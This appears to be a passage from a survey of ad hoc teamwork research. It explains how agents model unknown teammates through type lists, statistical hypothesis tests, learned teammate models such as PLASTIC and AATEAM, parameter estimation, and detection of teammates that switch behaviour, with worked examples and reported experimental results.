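The results so far assume that the list includes the teammate's true type. This is especially hard to guarantee when the teammate is also reasoning about the ad hoc agent, since each one's policy then depends on its beliefs about the other's. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, and look for a class of strategies broad enough to include the best strategies of players who are uncertain which strategy in the class they face. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that only small classes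 were known to work and that earlier researchers had proved several impossibility results. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. A computer can approximate these strategies ever more closely but cannot calculate how close its approximation is, so the construction solves the problem in theory but doesn't give designers a list they could use.

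An agent can succeed even when its list of types is incomplete. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a teammate that alternates left, right, left, right. The agent's list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated", each of which predicts only about half of the teammate's moves. If the task is to match the teammate's action once, the agent will succeed by the second move, because both types correctly predict "right" there. But if the only type on the list is "right, left, repeated" and the agent keeps relying on it, the agent will expect to succeed on every move and choose the wrong action each time.

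Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap the agent in this way, in a set of situations that it will never leave even though it could still complete the task and believes that it is about to. One remedy is to add a model to the list that learns from the teammate's observed actions. If the model is certain to learn the teammate's true behaviour, the agent will eventually escape.

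To find out how much inaccuracy is harmless, they compare HBA with an ideal "informed" agent that plans the same way but always knows its teammates' current and future types. Both receive a payoff of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Four guarantees, from weakest to strongest, hold under different conditions.

| If the informed agent … | then HBA … | provided that |
|---|---|---|
| has some chance of completing the task | also has some chance | HBA takes only actions that could really lead to completion |
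| completes the task with probability 1 | does so too | HBA enters only states that the informed agent might enter |
| completes the task with probability at least p | does so too | HBA chooses only actions that the informed agent might choose |
| completes the task within t steps with probability at least p | does so too | a probabilistic bisimulation links the two processes |

The conditions in the first three rows also require that the list is not critical, and the third guarantee holds exactly only without discounting.

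A probabilistic bisimulation between two processes groups their states so that, from any state in a group, both processes have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups. Both processes must start in the same group, and finished states are never grouped with unfinished ones. The agents can still take different actions. For example, an informed forager might wait on the east side of a heavy item, while a misinformed one waits on the west side. If the teammate needs the same number of steps to reach a free side in either case, the two positions can belong to the same group, and the mistake does not hurt performance.

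Standard software for checking models of random processes can test for a bisimulation, so a designer can verify a list before the task begins. But the test requires knowing the teammates' true types, so it can show that a list is adequate for anticipated teammates but cannot help an agent that has just met a stranger. The analysis covers only whether and when the team completes the task, and leaves other payoffs to future work.

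### Testing a hypothesis during play

An agent cannot tell from the posterior that every type on its list is wrong, because the posterior only compares the types with one another. In the junction example, type L goes left with probability 0.8 and type R with probability 0.3. Suppose the real teammate strictly alternates left and right. Each pair of moves then has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under type L and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under type R. After 40 moves, the posterior for type R is above 0.99, although the teammate goes left half the time.

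*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) presents a statistical test that lets an agent reject a hypothesis about a teammate without having an alternative. The hypothesis can be a single type or the expected policy over the whole list of types. Each time the teammate acts, the agent also draws an action from the hypothesis for the same history, building an artificial sequence alongside the real one. It scores how well each sequence fits the hypothesis and calculates the difference. To learn how large a difference chance alone would produce, it generates more artificial sequences and fits a curve to their differences. It rejects the hypothesis if the real difference is too unlikely to have arisen by chance.

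One of their three scores divides the observed action's probability under the hypothesis by that of the most likely action, and averages this ratio over time. Under type R, a right turn scores 1 and a left turn scores 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. A genuine type R would average 0.83 in the long run, but the alternating teammate averages only 0.71. This score can fail to detect a wrong hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that the teammate tosses a fair coin, every sequence scores 1, including strict alternation. The researchers therefore combine it with a score based on how typical the observed actions' probabilities are, and another that compares overall action frequencies with the predicted ones.

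They tested the method in 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps, with 2, 10 or 20 available actions. The teammates chose actions at random, with probabilities that changed from step to step. The hypothesis was correct in half of the interactions. Accuracy, the share of steps at which the test result was correct, was often close to 100%. The main exception was the frequency score used alone, which rarely detected a wrong hypothesis because all these teammates used every action about equally often in the long run. Average accuracy was 90% even when the agent generated only ten further sequences at each step. Using 50 sequences improved accuracy by up to 10%, and using 100 improved it almost no further. Each step took less than 10 milliseconds.

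The test was less reliable when teammates responded to the agent's actions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran it in the 78 games with the same three kinds of generated types. It usually accepted correct hypotheses but rejected incorrect ones only some of the time. The agent observes only the teammate's responses to its own actions, so it cannot detect differences that those actions never trigger. When the agent acted at random, which exposed more of the teammate's behaviour, accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees. Accuracy remained relatively low for neural networks, partly because two different networks may have almost identical action probabilities.

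Repeated testing can also reject a correct hypothesis by bad luck. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy reject a hypothesis at any step where its p-value, their measure of how surprising the real difference is, falls below 0.01, so an agent that checks thousands of times has thousands of chances to make this mistake. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares rerunning a fixed-sample test on growing data to p-hacking, the practice of repeating analyses until one looks significant.

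Their alternative treats the evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis. The gambler starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each observation. If the hypothesis is true, this factor is at most 1 on average, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the observer watches. Gauthier and colleagues use this approach to test whether players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, and extend it to test whether observed behaviour follows a specified policy.

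At the junctions, for example, the agent could bet against type R by backing a fair coin. A left turn multiplies the stake by 0.5 / 0.3 and a right turn by 0.5 / 0.7, so the average multiplier is exactly 1 if the teammate is type R. With the alternating teammate, the stake first passes 100 on move 49. The stake grows only if the agent backs an alternative that predicts the teammate's moves better than type R does.

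Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that, after persistent rejections, the agent construct a new hypothesis or fall back on a default such as a "maximin" strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be. In the first kitchen, the maximin choice is to carry onions, which guarantees a return of only 2, whereas an agent that found a correct new type could get 10.

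## Can models of past teammates predict new ones?

A designer who lists teammate types by hand has to guess how strangers will behave. PLASTIC (Planning and Learning to Adapt Swiftly to Teammates to Improve Cooperation) replaces much of this guesswork with what the ad hoc agent has learned, before the task, about each of its past teams. During the task, the agent works out which of those teams its new teammates most resemble and acts accordingly. Barrett and colleagues describe two forms of the method, PLASTIC-Model and PLASTIC-Policy. Both rely on new teammates behaving like some of the past ones.

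### Learning models or learning policies

PLASTIC-Model learns to predict what teammates will do. In the pursuit task, the agent watches each past team for 50,000 steps and trains a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests, to predict a predator's next move. The tests use the relative positions of the prey and the other predators, which squares beside the prey are taken, the predator's number in its team and its last two moves. Each decision tree then serves as a type. The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search, drawing one decision tree for each simulated future.

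PLASTIC-Policy does no planning during the task. The agent instead plays many practice games with each past team and records the state s, its own action a, the reward r and the next state s′. From these records it learns a policy for cooperating with that team. Barrett and colleagues used fitted Q iteration, which starts with every value at zero and repeatedly applies

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

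to the stored records, where γ is the discount factor. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q, the estimated long-term reward.

The agent also keeps the records, because this policy does not help it recognise the team. After each move by its new teammates, the agent searches each past team's records for the situation most like the one before the move and looks up what happened next. The closer the recorded outcome is to the real one, the better that team matches. The agent follows the policy for the best-matching team and can switch whenever another team becomes a better match.

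PLASTIC-Model suits tasks that the agent can simulate accurately and search quickly. Pursuit on a 20-by-20 grid has about 10¹³ states, but only collisions have random results, so search is still practical. In simulated football, positions are continuous and kicks are noisy, so search takes a lot of computation, and the planner may choose actions that work only in its inaccurate simulator. PLASTIC-Policy avoids both problems by learning from games played in the environment itself.

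PLASTIC-Policy is at a disadvantage when teammates behave differently from each other, because it needs a policy for each team rather than a model of each behaviour. If each of three teammates can follow any of seven behaviours, there are 84 possible combinations, all of which PLASTIC-Model could cover with seven models.

### A more forgiving update

Bayes' rule can penalize a learned model too heavily for one mistake. Suppose model A predicts nine of a teammate's ten actions with certainty but gives the tenth a probability of 0. Model B gives every action a probability of 0.2, equivalent to guessing at random among the five possible moves in pursuit. Bayes' rule multiplies these probabilities, so A's likelihood is 0 and B gets all the posterior probability, even though A is far more useful.

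Both forms of PLASTIC use the polynomial weights algorithm instead. After each action, the agent multiplies a model's weight by

1 − η × (1 − probability the model gave to the action)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The loss parameter η is at most 0.5, so no single mistake can do more than halve a model's weight before rescaling. With equal starting weights, the ten actions give these results:

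| Update | Model A | Model B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0 | 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001 | 0% |
| Polynomial weights, η = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006 | 99% |
| Polynomial weights, η = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.434 | 67% |

A smaller η is more forgiving but slower to separate good models from bad ones.

Barrett and colleagues state that the algorithm converges to the true model if that model is on the list. This holds for a fully predictable teammate but can fail for one that acts partly at random. Suppose a teammate goes left in 70 of 100 moves and right in the rest, and the list contains the true model, which gives left a probability of 0.7, and a model that always predicts left. With η = 0.5, the overconfident model ends with about 97% of the weight, whereas Bayes' rule would have eliminated it the first time the teammate went right.

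Another, simpler way to protect model A is to have it give its predicted actions a probability of 0.999 and the missed one 0.001. Bayes' rule would then leave A with 99.99% of the posterior. Barrett and colleagues mention only informal tests as evidence for preferring polynomial weights to Bayes' rule.

### Pursuit with students' teams

Students at Bar-Ilan University wrote the teammates for the main pursuit tests as coursework. Their assignment was to program four predators that capture the prey quickly, and their teachers did not mention ad hoc teamwork. One class supplied 29 teams of widely varying quality, and the researchers selected another 12 from an earlier class for their competence.

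In each trial, the ad hoc agent replaced one predator in a student's team on a 20-by-20 grid. The team then had 500 steps to capture the prey as often as possible, and the prey reappeared elsewhere after each capture. The baseline agent copied the predator it had replaced, so the team played as its author intended.

Barrett and colleagues first gave PLASTIC-Model four hand-written models, including the "greedy" and "teammate-aware" predators described earlier. None of the four was the true model of a student's team. Even so, the agent's teams captured the prey 13.36 times on average, about a third more than the copying baseline's 9.97.

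They then replaced the hand-written models with decision trees learned from the 29 teams. The number of captures fell at each step as the agent knew less about its teammates:

1. It planned with the teammates' actual program.
2. It planned with a tree learned from the right team.
3. It had to choose among all 29 trees.
4. It had only the 28 trees learned from other teams.

The last case is a leave-one-out test, the only one of the four with truly new teammates. All the differences were statistically significant, but the total loss was modest, and the agent with 28 trees still beat the copying baseline. It also beat that baseline by a wide margin when it had trees from all 29 teams and met the 12 teams from the other class.

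In these comparisons, the ad hoc agent both predicts its teammates and plans by searching ahead, while many students' predators were far from optimal. The agent could therefore outplay the predator it replaced even if its predictions were mediocre. Comparing learned models with hand-written ones is a better test of what past teammates contribute, because both agents plan in the same way.

*Learning Teammate Models for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Barrett, Stone and colleagues, 2012) reports this comparison for an earlier version of the experiment. With the 29 teams the agent had studied, learned trees led to faster captures of the prey than the four models hand-written by an expert. With the 12 unfamiliar teams, the hand-written models were slightly but significantly faster.

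The hand-written models did not win by predicting better. The 2017 article measures the agent's knowledge of a teammate as

K = 1 − D(true, predicted) / D(true, uniform)

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. K is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every action the same probability, and negative for worse ones. Its average over states and teammates was as follows:

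| Teammates | Models available to the agent | Average K |
|---|---|---|
| 29 teams | Four hand-written models | 0.098 |
| 29 teams | Learned trees, including the current team's | 0.301 |
| 29 teams | Learned trees, excluding the current team's | 0.280 |
| 12 other teams | Four hand-written models | 0.156 |
| 12 other teams | Learned trees from the 29 teams | 0.318 |

Removing the current team's own tree reduced K by only 0.021, which supports the premise that these teams resemble one another. With the 12 other teams, the learned trees scored about twice as high as the hand-written models, but the 2012 experiment found no resulting increase in captures. The two set-ups differed slightly, because the 2012 predators sometimes failed to move. Still, as in the two kitchens, a more accurate prediction does not necessarily raise the return.

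### Adding a few observations of the new team

Sometimes the agent can watch its new teammates briefly before it joins them. A hundred steps of observation are too few to train a good decision tree from scratch, so the TwoStageTransfer algorithm supplements them with records of past teams. Barrett, Stone and colleagues tested it with the same students' teams in *Teamwork with Limited Knowledge of Teammates* (2013).

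The algorithm has to decide how much weight to give each past team's records. It first combines each past team's records separately with the new observations, tries ten weights, and keeps the one that gives the best predictions on new observations held back from training. It then ranks the past teams by these weights and adds their records to a common pool in that order, choosing the best weight again each time. Finally, it trains one tree on the pool and the new observations. With 28 past teams, this takes 560 trials, whereas testing every combination of weights would take 10²⁸.

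With 100 steps of observations of the new team, TwoStageTransfer outperformed three existing algorithms for reusing old data. The agent did best when it added the new tree to the 28 old ones, significantly outperforming the old trees alone. Increasing the observations from 10 steps to 100 made no significant difference, but increasing them from 100 to 1,000 did.

Barrett and colleagues' averages for the 2012 experiment exclude the few episodes in which the agent failed to capture the prey within 10,000 steps. The agent planned with two trees, one transferred and one learned only from the new team. It failed in 12 of 1,000 episodes when it had seen 100 steps of the new team, and in 13 when it had seen 10 steps. The analysis of "critical" lists in the previous section covers this risk, that an agent may never finish because its models are wrong.

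### Half field offense

Half field offense is a shortened form of simulated robot football. Attackers start near the halfway line and try to score against defenders and a goalkeeper. They fail if the defence wins the ball, if the ball leaves the half in play or if 50 seconds pass. *Cooperating with Unknown Teammates in Complex Domains* (Barrett and Stone, 2015) used it to test PLASTIC-Policy in games of two against two and four against five.

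The teammates came from six of the top eight teams in the 2013 RoboCup simulation league, an annual competition between research groups, and from agent2d, a basic team whose code is public. The agent played 100,000 practice games with each of the seven teams and learned a policy for each. It chose among high-level actions such as shooting, dribbling and passing to a particular teammate. In each of 1,000 trials, it joined a randomly chosen team from the seven for 25 games without knowing which team it was.

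The table compares its results with four baselines, using the share of games in which the attackers scored. In the first, the team played without the ad hoc agent. In the second, the agent used a single policy trained on the combined records of all seven teams. In the third, a "bandit" tried different policies and gradually favoured those that scored most often. In the fourth, the agent always used the correct policy for its team.

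| | Two against two | Four against five |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker short | 0.190 | 0.290 |
| Bandit, over 100 games | 0.377 | 0.341 |
| Single combined policy | 0.382 | 0.350 |
| Bandit, after long learning | 0.418 (about 10,000 games) | 0.357 (about 20,000 games) |

PLASTIC-Policy matched the correct policy within the 25 games. It beat the combined policy from the start in the smaller game and from the third game in the larger one. The bandit learns only from whether each game ends in a goal, while PLASTIC-Policy learns from every observed movement. After five games, the correct team had the highest weight in 90% of trials. In the smaller game, that team's average weight took more than 15 games to pass 0.9, but the agent could choose the right policy as soon as the team's weight was the highest.

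Having a competent extra player mattered more than identifying the team. In the smaller game, a randomly chosen policy scored within ten percentage points of the correct one, but with one attacker missing, the team scored less than half as often as it did with the combined policy.

These experiments also never tested the agent with a new team. It had practised with all seven, so it had to recognise a familiar team, which is much easier than cooperating with an unfamiliar one. *RecBayes* (2025) describes PLASTIC as a way to identify known teams, and notes that it was designed for environments the agent can observe fully.

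### Blending advice with attention networks

PLASTIC-Policy follows one past team's policy at a time, which is a weakness if the new team resembles two old ones. *AATEAM* (Chen, Andrejczuk and colleagues, 2020) combines the recommendations of all the policies at every decision. It also uses the sequence of play so far, whereas PLASTIC-Policy compares one change of position at a time.

AATEAM has a neural network for each past team. The researchers first learn a policy for playing with that team, then record successful games played with the policy and train the network to choose the same actions. The network reads the states in order and uses an attention mechanism to weight each earlier state by its relevance to the current decision. For example, a pass that opened up the defence several moves ago may matter more than the latest step. The network uses the weighted sum of the states and the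 agent's earlier actions to assign a probability to each possible action.

Each network also learns to make two of its internal vectors match. One summarises the states the agent has seen, and the other is a prediction of the current state from what came before. If the distance d between them is small, play is developing as it did with that past team. AATEAM weights each network in proportion to e^(−10d), averages the networks' action probabilities using these weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

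Suppose two networks have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, which give them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The first network gives passing a probability of 0.50 and shooting 0.45, while the second gives passing 0.05 and shooting 0.90. The weighted averages are 0.45 for passing and 0.50 for shooting, so AATEAM shoots, whereas an agent that followed only the best-matching network would pass.

Chen and colleagues tested the method in two-against-two games with five RoboCup teams familiar to the agent and five new to it. They ran 10 trials of 1,000 games for each teammate. Both AATEAM and PLASTIC-Policy scored more often than the original pair of attackers, with both familiar and new teammates. AATEAM's advantage over PLASTIC-Policy was statistically significant for eight of the ten teams. The exceptions were the familiar team axiom and the new team ubc, which seldom passes and so gives any partner little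 chance to help.

Search speed, as well as better blending, may explain this advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that PLASTIC-Policy sometimes switched between policies because it failed to find the closest record within the 100 milliseconds allowed per decision. A faster search might therefore have narrowed the gap.

Both methods are also limited because each policy was trained with a single team that never changed, so its training didn't reward actions for helping the agent identify its teammates. In the earlier example of the two jobs, a policy trained with type L would choose job A immediately, and one trained with type R would choose job B. Neither would wait for one more move, even though waiting raised the expected reward.

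### How similar are new teammates to old ones?

Neves and Sardinha (2022), in *Learning to Cooperate with Completely Unknown Teammates*, tested the premise in half field offense by removing the current teammate's policy from the agent's library, so the agent knew four teammates and played with a fifth. They compared PLASTIC-Policy with their extension of it, OTLPP. After 25 games, OTLPP copies the neural network for the most similar past teammate and keeps training the copy with the new teammate. For four of the five teammates, the table shows the share of games in which the agent and its teammate scored.

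| New teammate | PLASTIC-Policy | OTLPP | Gain from adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| receptivity | 0.47 | 0.52 | +0.05 |
| aut | 0.55 | 0.58 | +0.03 |
| helios | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.01 |
| gliders | 0.53 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

A policy for a different teammate, left unchanged, did nearly as well as one that the agent kept adapting to its actual partner. Adaptation helped most with receptivity, a team from 2019, where the gain was 0.05. The other three teams date from 2013. Adaptation should help more with newer teams if they differ more from the old ones, but one team is too few to show that the age gap was the reason.

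The teammates in all these experiments were likely to be alike, because many RoboCup teams are built on agent2d's code and the students in each class worked on the same assignment. Barrett and colleagues did nothing to make their teammates similar, so the results are good evidence that independent programmers often produce similar behaviour for a narrow task. They are much weaker evidence about partners from a different tradition, such as people.

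Teammates of the same type can also differ from one another. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (2023) argues that most earlier methods learn less robust strategies because they train a response to each type without considering how individual teammates of that type vary. The 2012 pursuit experiment included a mild version of this problem. The agent had trained only with predators that failed to move on 10% of their turns, but the predators it then met had individual failure rates of up to 20%. With familiar teams, choosing among the learned trees was still not significantly worse than planning with the true program.

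PLASTIC has no safeguard for new teammates who are very different from past ones. Suppose that every past teammate in the first kitchen carried onions, so the agent learned only to fetch plates. If its new teammate also fetches plates, the team earns 0 in every round, while an agent that knew nothing about past teammates and carried onions would earn 10. Like a posterior, the weights don't show when every model is wrong. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that performance with very different teammates may be "arbitrarily bad". They suggest falling back on a strategy with a guaranteed minimum return, but leave open how to calculate one for tasks this complex.

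## What if a teammate's skills or goals are unknown, or its behaviour changes?

Two foragers may both follow the rule "go to the furthest item you can see" and still head for different items, because one can see further. A fixed list of types would need 1,000 versions of this one rule to cover ten view distances, ten view angles and ten skill levels, and the agent would have to check all of them after every move. In Albrecht and Stone's *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, a type can instead contain unknown continuous parameters, and the agent estimates their values as it plays.

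### Estimating parameters within a type

The agent keeps one set of parameter estimates for each type, along with the usual posterior over types. After each of the teammate's actions, it selects some of the types and re-estimates their parameters. It then updates the posterior with Bayes' rule, using each type's current estimates to calculate the probability of the action.

Suppose a teammate walks towards an item four squares away and ignores another seven squares away in a different direction. If it follows the "furthest item" rule, its view distance is probably between four and seven squares. An agent that had fixed the distance at nine would treat the move as evidence against the rule. In the experiments, each type gave its intended action a probability of about 0.96 and the other four about 0.01 each, so a single move like this would cut the true type's likelihood by a factor of about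 100. If the other four actions had zero probability, one such move would eliminate the true type before the agent found the right parameters.

A new estimate can also change what the type would have in memory. These foragers keep walking to a chosen destination until they reach it. If the agent lowers its estimate of the view distance, its simulated forager may be heading for an item that it could not have seen at that distance, so the agent has to rerun the type from the start with the new value.

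Albrecht and Stone tested three ways to estimate the parameters:

- Approximate gradient ascent (AGA) calculates the probability of the latest action at five evenly spaced values of a parameter, fits a curve to the results and moves the estimate uphill.
- Approximate Bayesian updating (ABU) fits the same kind of curve and multiplies it by a probability distribution over the parameter's values, so it retains evidence from earlier actions.
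- Exact global optimisation (EGO) searches for the combination of parameters that makes the teammate's whole history most probable. It tried only ten combinations per update.

To save time, the agent can re-estimate just one type after each action. It can draw that type from the posterior, which favours types that look likely. Or it can use a bandit algorithm, which favours types whose estimates have been changing most but still tries the others.

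In tests on the level-based foraging tasks described earlier, an agent with the correct parameters completed 98% of tasks with one teammate and 79% with two. An agent with random parameters that it never updated completed only 71% and 41%. It often failed by repeating the same wrong actions forever, which is the problem that makes a list of types "critical".

Re-estimating a single type worked about as well as re-estimating all four and took roughly a quarter of the computation. The bandit algorithm was significantly better than drawing from the posterior in all but one comparison, where the two tied. The posterior often concentrated on one type early, and the agent then neglected its estimates for the others.

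EGO completed the most tasks, followed by ABU and then AGA. The table shows the average final probability of the true type in the smaller task, when the agent re-estimated every type.

| Parameter estimates | Seconds per update of one type | Final probability of the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never updated | – | 0.314 |
| AGA | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| ABU | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| EGO | about 1 | 0.482 |
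| Correct for the true type | – | 0.975 |

By the end of a task, the agent gave the type it rated most likely an average probability above 0.9 with every method, so it was often confident in the wrong type. ABU's estimates of individual parameters were more accurate than EGO's, but EGO more often found the right combination, which mattered more for planning.

The earlier guarantee that an agent's predictions eventually become correct doesn't apply to continuous parameters, because a continuous prior gives any exact value a probability of zero, which violates the theorem's condition. ABU and EGO can still converge on the right value in simple cases, such as a teammate that chooses between two actions with a fixed but unknown probability.

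### Learning from completed tasks

A single step north is weak evidence about a forager's parameters, because several items may lie to the north. Collecting an item is stronger evidence, because it shows the agent which item the forager was heading for. *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution* (Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues, 2022) presents OEATE, a method built around this stronger evidence. It suits teams whose members each choose their own tasks from a known set.

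For every teammate and type, the agent keeps a fixed number of "estimators". Each one consists of guessed parameter values, the task that a teammate with those values would choose, and a record of successes and failures. When the teammate completes a task, the agent

1. checks every estimator's prediction and updates its record;
2. copies the parameter values of successful estimators into a pool for that type;
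3. discards estimators that have failed too often;
4. creates replacements, some at random and some by combining values from the pool;
5. gives each type a probability based on how well its estimators have predicted.

The pool lets the agent find good values for each parameter separately and combine them later. With three parameters and 1,000 possible values for each, random guessing would take a billion attempts on average to find the right combination. If wrong values succeed no more than ten times per pool, the researchers' analysis gives a limit of about four million attempts, multiplied by a constant.

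They also prove that OEATE finds the true type and parameters as the number of tasks grows without limit. The proof assumes that the true combination of type and parameters predicts tasks best and that every wrong combination succeeds only a limited number of times. The second assumption is hard to meet with continuous parameters. For example, foragers with view distances of 7.00 and 7.01 squares will choose the same item almost every time, so the wrong value could keep succeeding indefinitely, though such a small error would rarely affect planning.

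Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues compared OEATE with AGA, ABU and POMCP, a planner that represents its beliefs as a sample of possible types and parameters. In foraging and in a pursuit game with several prey, OEATE's estimates were more accurate in most cases, but its teams completed more tasks in only some of them. *On-line Estimators for Ad-hoc Task Execution* (do Carmo Alves, Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the advantage in accuracy was clear when there were many tasks to observe (p < 0.002). With a longer list of types, OEATE still did better in most cases, but the reported p < 0.11 does not meet the usual 5% standard.

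The agent also has to know who completed which task. In tests where it could see only part of the grid, the researchers gave it this information even for tasks it couldn't see. They note that a real system would need some kind of signal, such as radio transmitters on the boxes.

### What a partner can do

Knowing how far a partner can see when foraging does little to help an agent predict how that partner will behave in a kitchen. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, look for knowledge about a partner that an agent can reuse in new tasks. They describe the partner by a list of capabilities that it either has or lacks. An action succeeds only if the partner has every capability the action requires, and otherwise changes nothing.

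Their method, CE-CM, infers this list by simulation. After a task, the agent samples possible lists, plans how the team would have done the task under each one, and favours the lists whose plans resemble what happened. Suppose the agent is a robot, and its partner leaves a heavy box for it to carry even though the partner is beside the box and the robot is across the room. If the partner could lift the box, the best plan would have been for the partner to carry it, so the robot infers that the partner probably can't. It then plans to move heavy objects itself in later chores. It learns nothing about whether the partner can reach high shelves unless the task involved a high shelf.

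In simulated household chores, CE-CM recovered useful estimates after a few tasks and assigned partners fewer actions that they could not perform. People are harder to interpret, since someone who can lift a box may prefer not to. The 225 Overcooked trajectories collected from 15 people often differed substantially from the planner's. A second version, CE-CM-Div, compares the observed behaviour with a variety of plans for each list of capabilities, and its estimates were substantially better. The study tested whether the method could infer capabilities from recorded play, not whether people worked better with an agent that used it.

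The method also assumes that the partner knows what both agents can do. A person who has just met a robot may overestimate its strength and leave the box for it, and CE-CM could then wrongly infer that the person is weak.

### When goals differ

Some teammates can help but have different goals. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have private goals, but Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) observe in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* that most research gives the whole team one reward. In their version of the problem, the agent must also decide whether to cooperate. A goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and either a teammate shares it or the agent can achieve it alone.

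One of their tasks is a grid with a goal in each corner and another in the centre. A corner gives a reward of 1 to an agent that prefers it, but only if both agents go there. The centre gives a reward of 0.2 to an agent that goes there alone, and neither agent can leave a goal after reaching it. If an agent estimates that its partner will join it in a preferred corner with probability q, its expected reward for going there is q. It should therefore try to cooperate whenever q is above 0.2, even if its partner will probably not come.

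The GRILL method learns in two stages. It first imitates recorded agents to learn how to pursue each goal, then uses reinforcement learning to decide which goal to pursue. The stages are separate because the best way to reach an apple is the same for every agent, while the value of going for it depends on both agents' preferences.

GRILL earned higher returns than three other methods in this task and in level-based foraging with three kinds of fruit. When the agents shared no goals, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent chose the correct tile on the first grid less than 30% of the time. In foraging, GRILL pursued worthwhile goals over 90% of the time whether or not the agents' goals overlapped. However, when they did overlap, it passed up opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods.

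Each agent in these tests displayed a noisy cue to its goals. Adding a component that predicted the teammate's actions raised GRILL's average return in foraging by 5.5% when the cue was fairly clear, by 95.2% when it was very noisy and by 142.6% when the researchers removed the cue. An agent gains most from studying its teammate's behaviour when it has no easier way to learn the teammate's goals, such as asking.

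### Teammates that switch type

A long record of one behaviour makes a switch to another hard to recognise. Suppose one type goes left with probability 0.9, another goes right with probability 0.9, and the agent starts with equal priors. The teammate goes left ten times, then changes type and goes right every time. Each move to the left divides the odds on the type that usually goes right by nine, and each move to the right multiplies them by nine. The agent therefore needs to see ten moves to the right to return to even odds, and would need 100 if the teammate had first gone left 100 times.

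The sum posterior described earlier also needs ten moves to the right to reach 0.5, because it counts old and new moves equally.

One remedy is to let the belief decay toward the prior. Before each update, the agent replaces its posterior with

(1 − ε) × posterior + ε × prior

This calculation is correct if the teammate has a probability ε of drawing a new type from the prior before each move. With ε = 0.05, the belief in the "right" type changes as follows.

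| Moves seen | Bayes' rule alone | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ten left | 0.0000000003 | 0.003 |
| Ten left, one right | 0.000000003 | 0.21 |
| Ten left, two right | 0.00000002 | 0.72 |
| Ten left, three right | 0.0000002 | 0.96 |
| Ten left, ten right | 0.5 | 0.997 |

The faster recovery also brings false alarms. A teammate that has not changed still goes right one time in ten, and each time it does, the agent's belief in the wrong type jumps to about 0.21. A smaller ε reduces these false alarms but slows the response to real changes.

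An agent can also detect when a teammate changes and discard the evidence from before then. Ravula, Alkoby and Stone (2019), in *Ad Hoc Teamwork with Behavior Switching Agents*, do this with ConvCPD. The agent builds a table with one row per type and one column per recent time step. Each entry is the probability that a teammate of that type would take the action observed at that step. The row for the teammate's current type has mostly high values, so when the teammate switches type, the high values move to another row. Seen as an image, the table then shows a bright line that breaks and continues at a different height. Ravula and colleagues therefore trained a convolutional neural network, a kind often used to classify images, to recognise the break. With six types, the network chooses among 31 answers: one for no change and one for each of the 30 possible switches.

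They tested it in a version of pursuit with two predators and six stationary prey. The teammate's type was the prey it was chasing, and this could change during the task. Both predators had to capture the same prey, and a predator that began a capture could not move again, so a wrong guess could make the team fail. The teammate's movements were also noisy, with the best step toward its prey taken only about 60% of the time when all its moves were available.

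The network's accuracy depended heavily on how many time steps it could use:

| Time steps in the table | Changes classified correctly | Mean squared error in timing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 16 | 72% | 2.4 |
| 14 | 53% | 3.5 |
| 10 | 22% | 4.2 |

Over 150 trials, teams finished sooner with the 20-step version than with an agent that ignored possible switches. With the 14-step or 10-step version, they took longer than with that agent. An existing Bayesian change detector did worst. It assumes the data follow one fixed pattern between changes, but a predator chasing a single prey may go right for a while and then up, which can look like a change of type. With teammates that never switched, the 20-step version did no measurable harm.

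The long window also delays detection. The network checks for a change at the middle of the table, so with 20 steps the agent recognises a switch about ten steps after it happens. It can then use those ten steps as evidence about the new type. The network must be trained on simulated examples of each type, so it can't detect a switch to a behaviour that nobody anticipated.

### Teammates that respond to the agent

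A teammate may also change its behaviour in response to the ad hoc agent, so the agent may be able to lead it to a better way of working. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) studies two-player teams in which the agent knows more about the environment and tries to steer its teammate toward the best joint result. Mirsky and colleagues describe work by Agmon and others that assumes the teammate follows a known best-response rule. The agent then plans a sequence of actions that will lead the teammate to a chosen outcome.

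Suppose an agent and its teammate are cooks who can each work at a small pot or a large one. They earn 6 points per round if both use the small pot, 10 if both use the large one and 0 if they separate. Both have been using the small pot, and the teammate always goes to the pot that the agent used in the previous round. If the agent moves to the large pot and stays there, the team earns 0 in that round and 10 in every later one. Over three rounds this gives 20 points, compared with 18 for staying at the small pot. An agent that only responds to its teammate's latest choice would never move.

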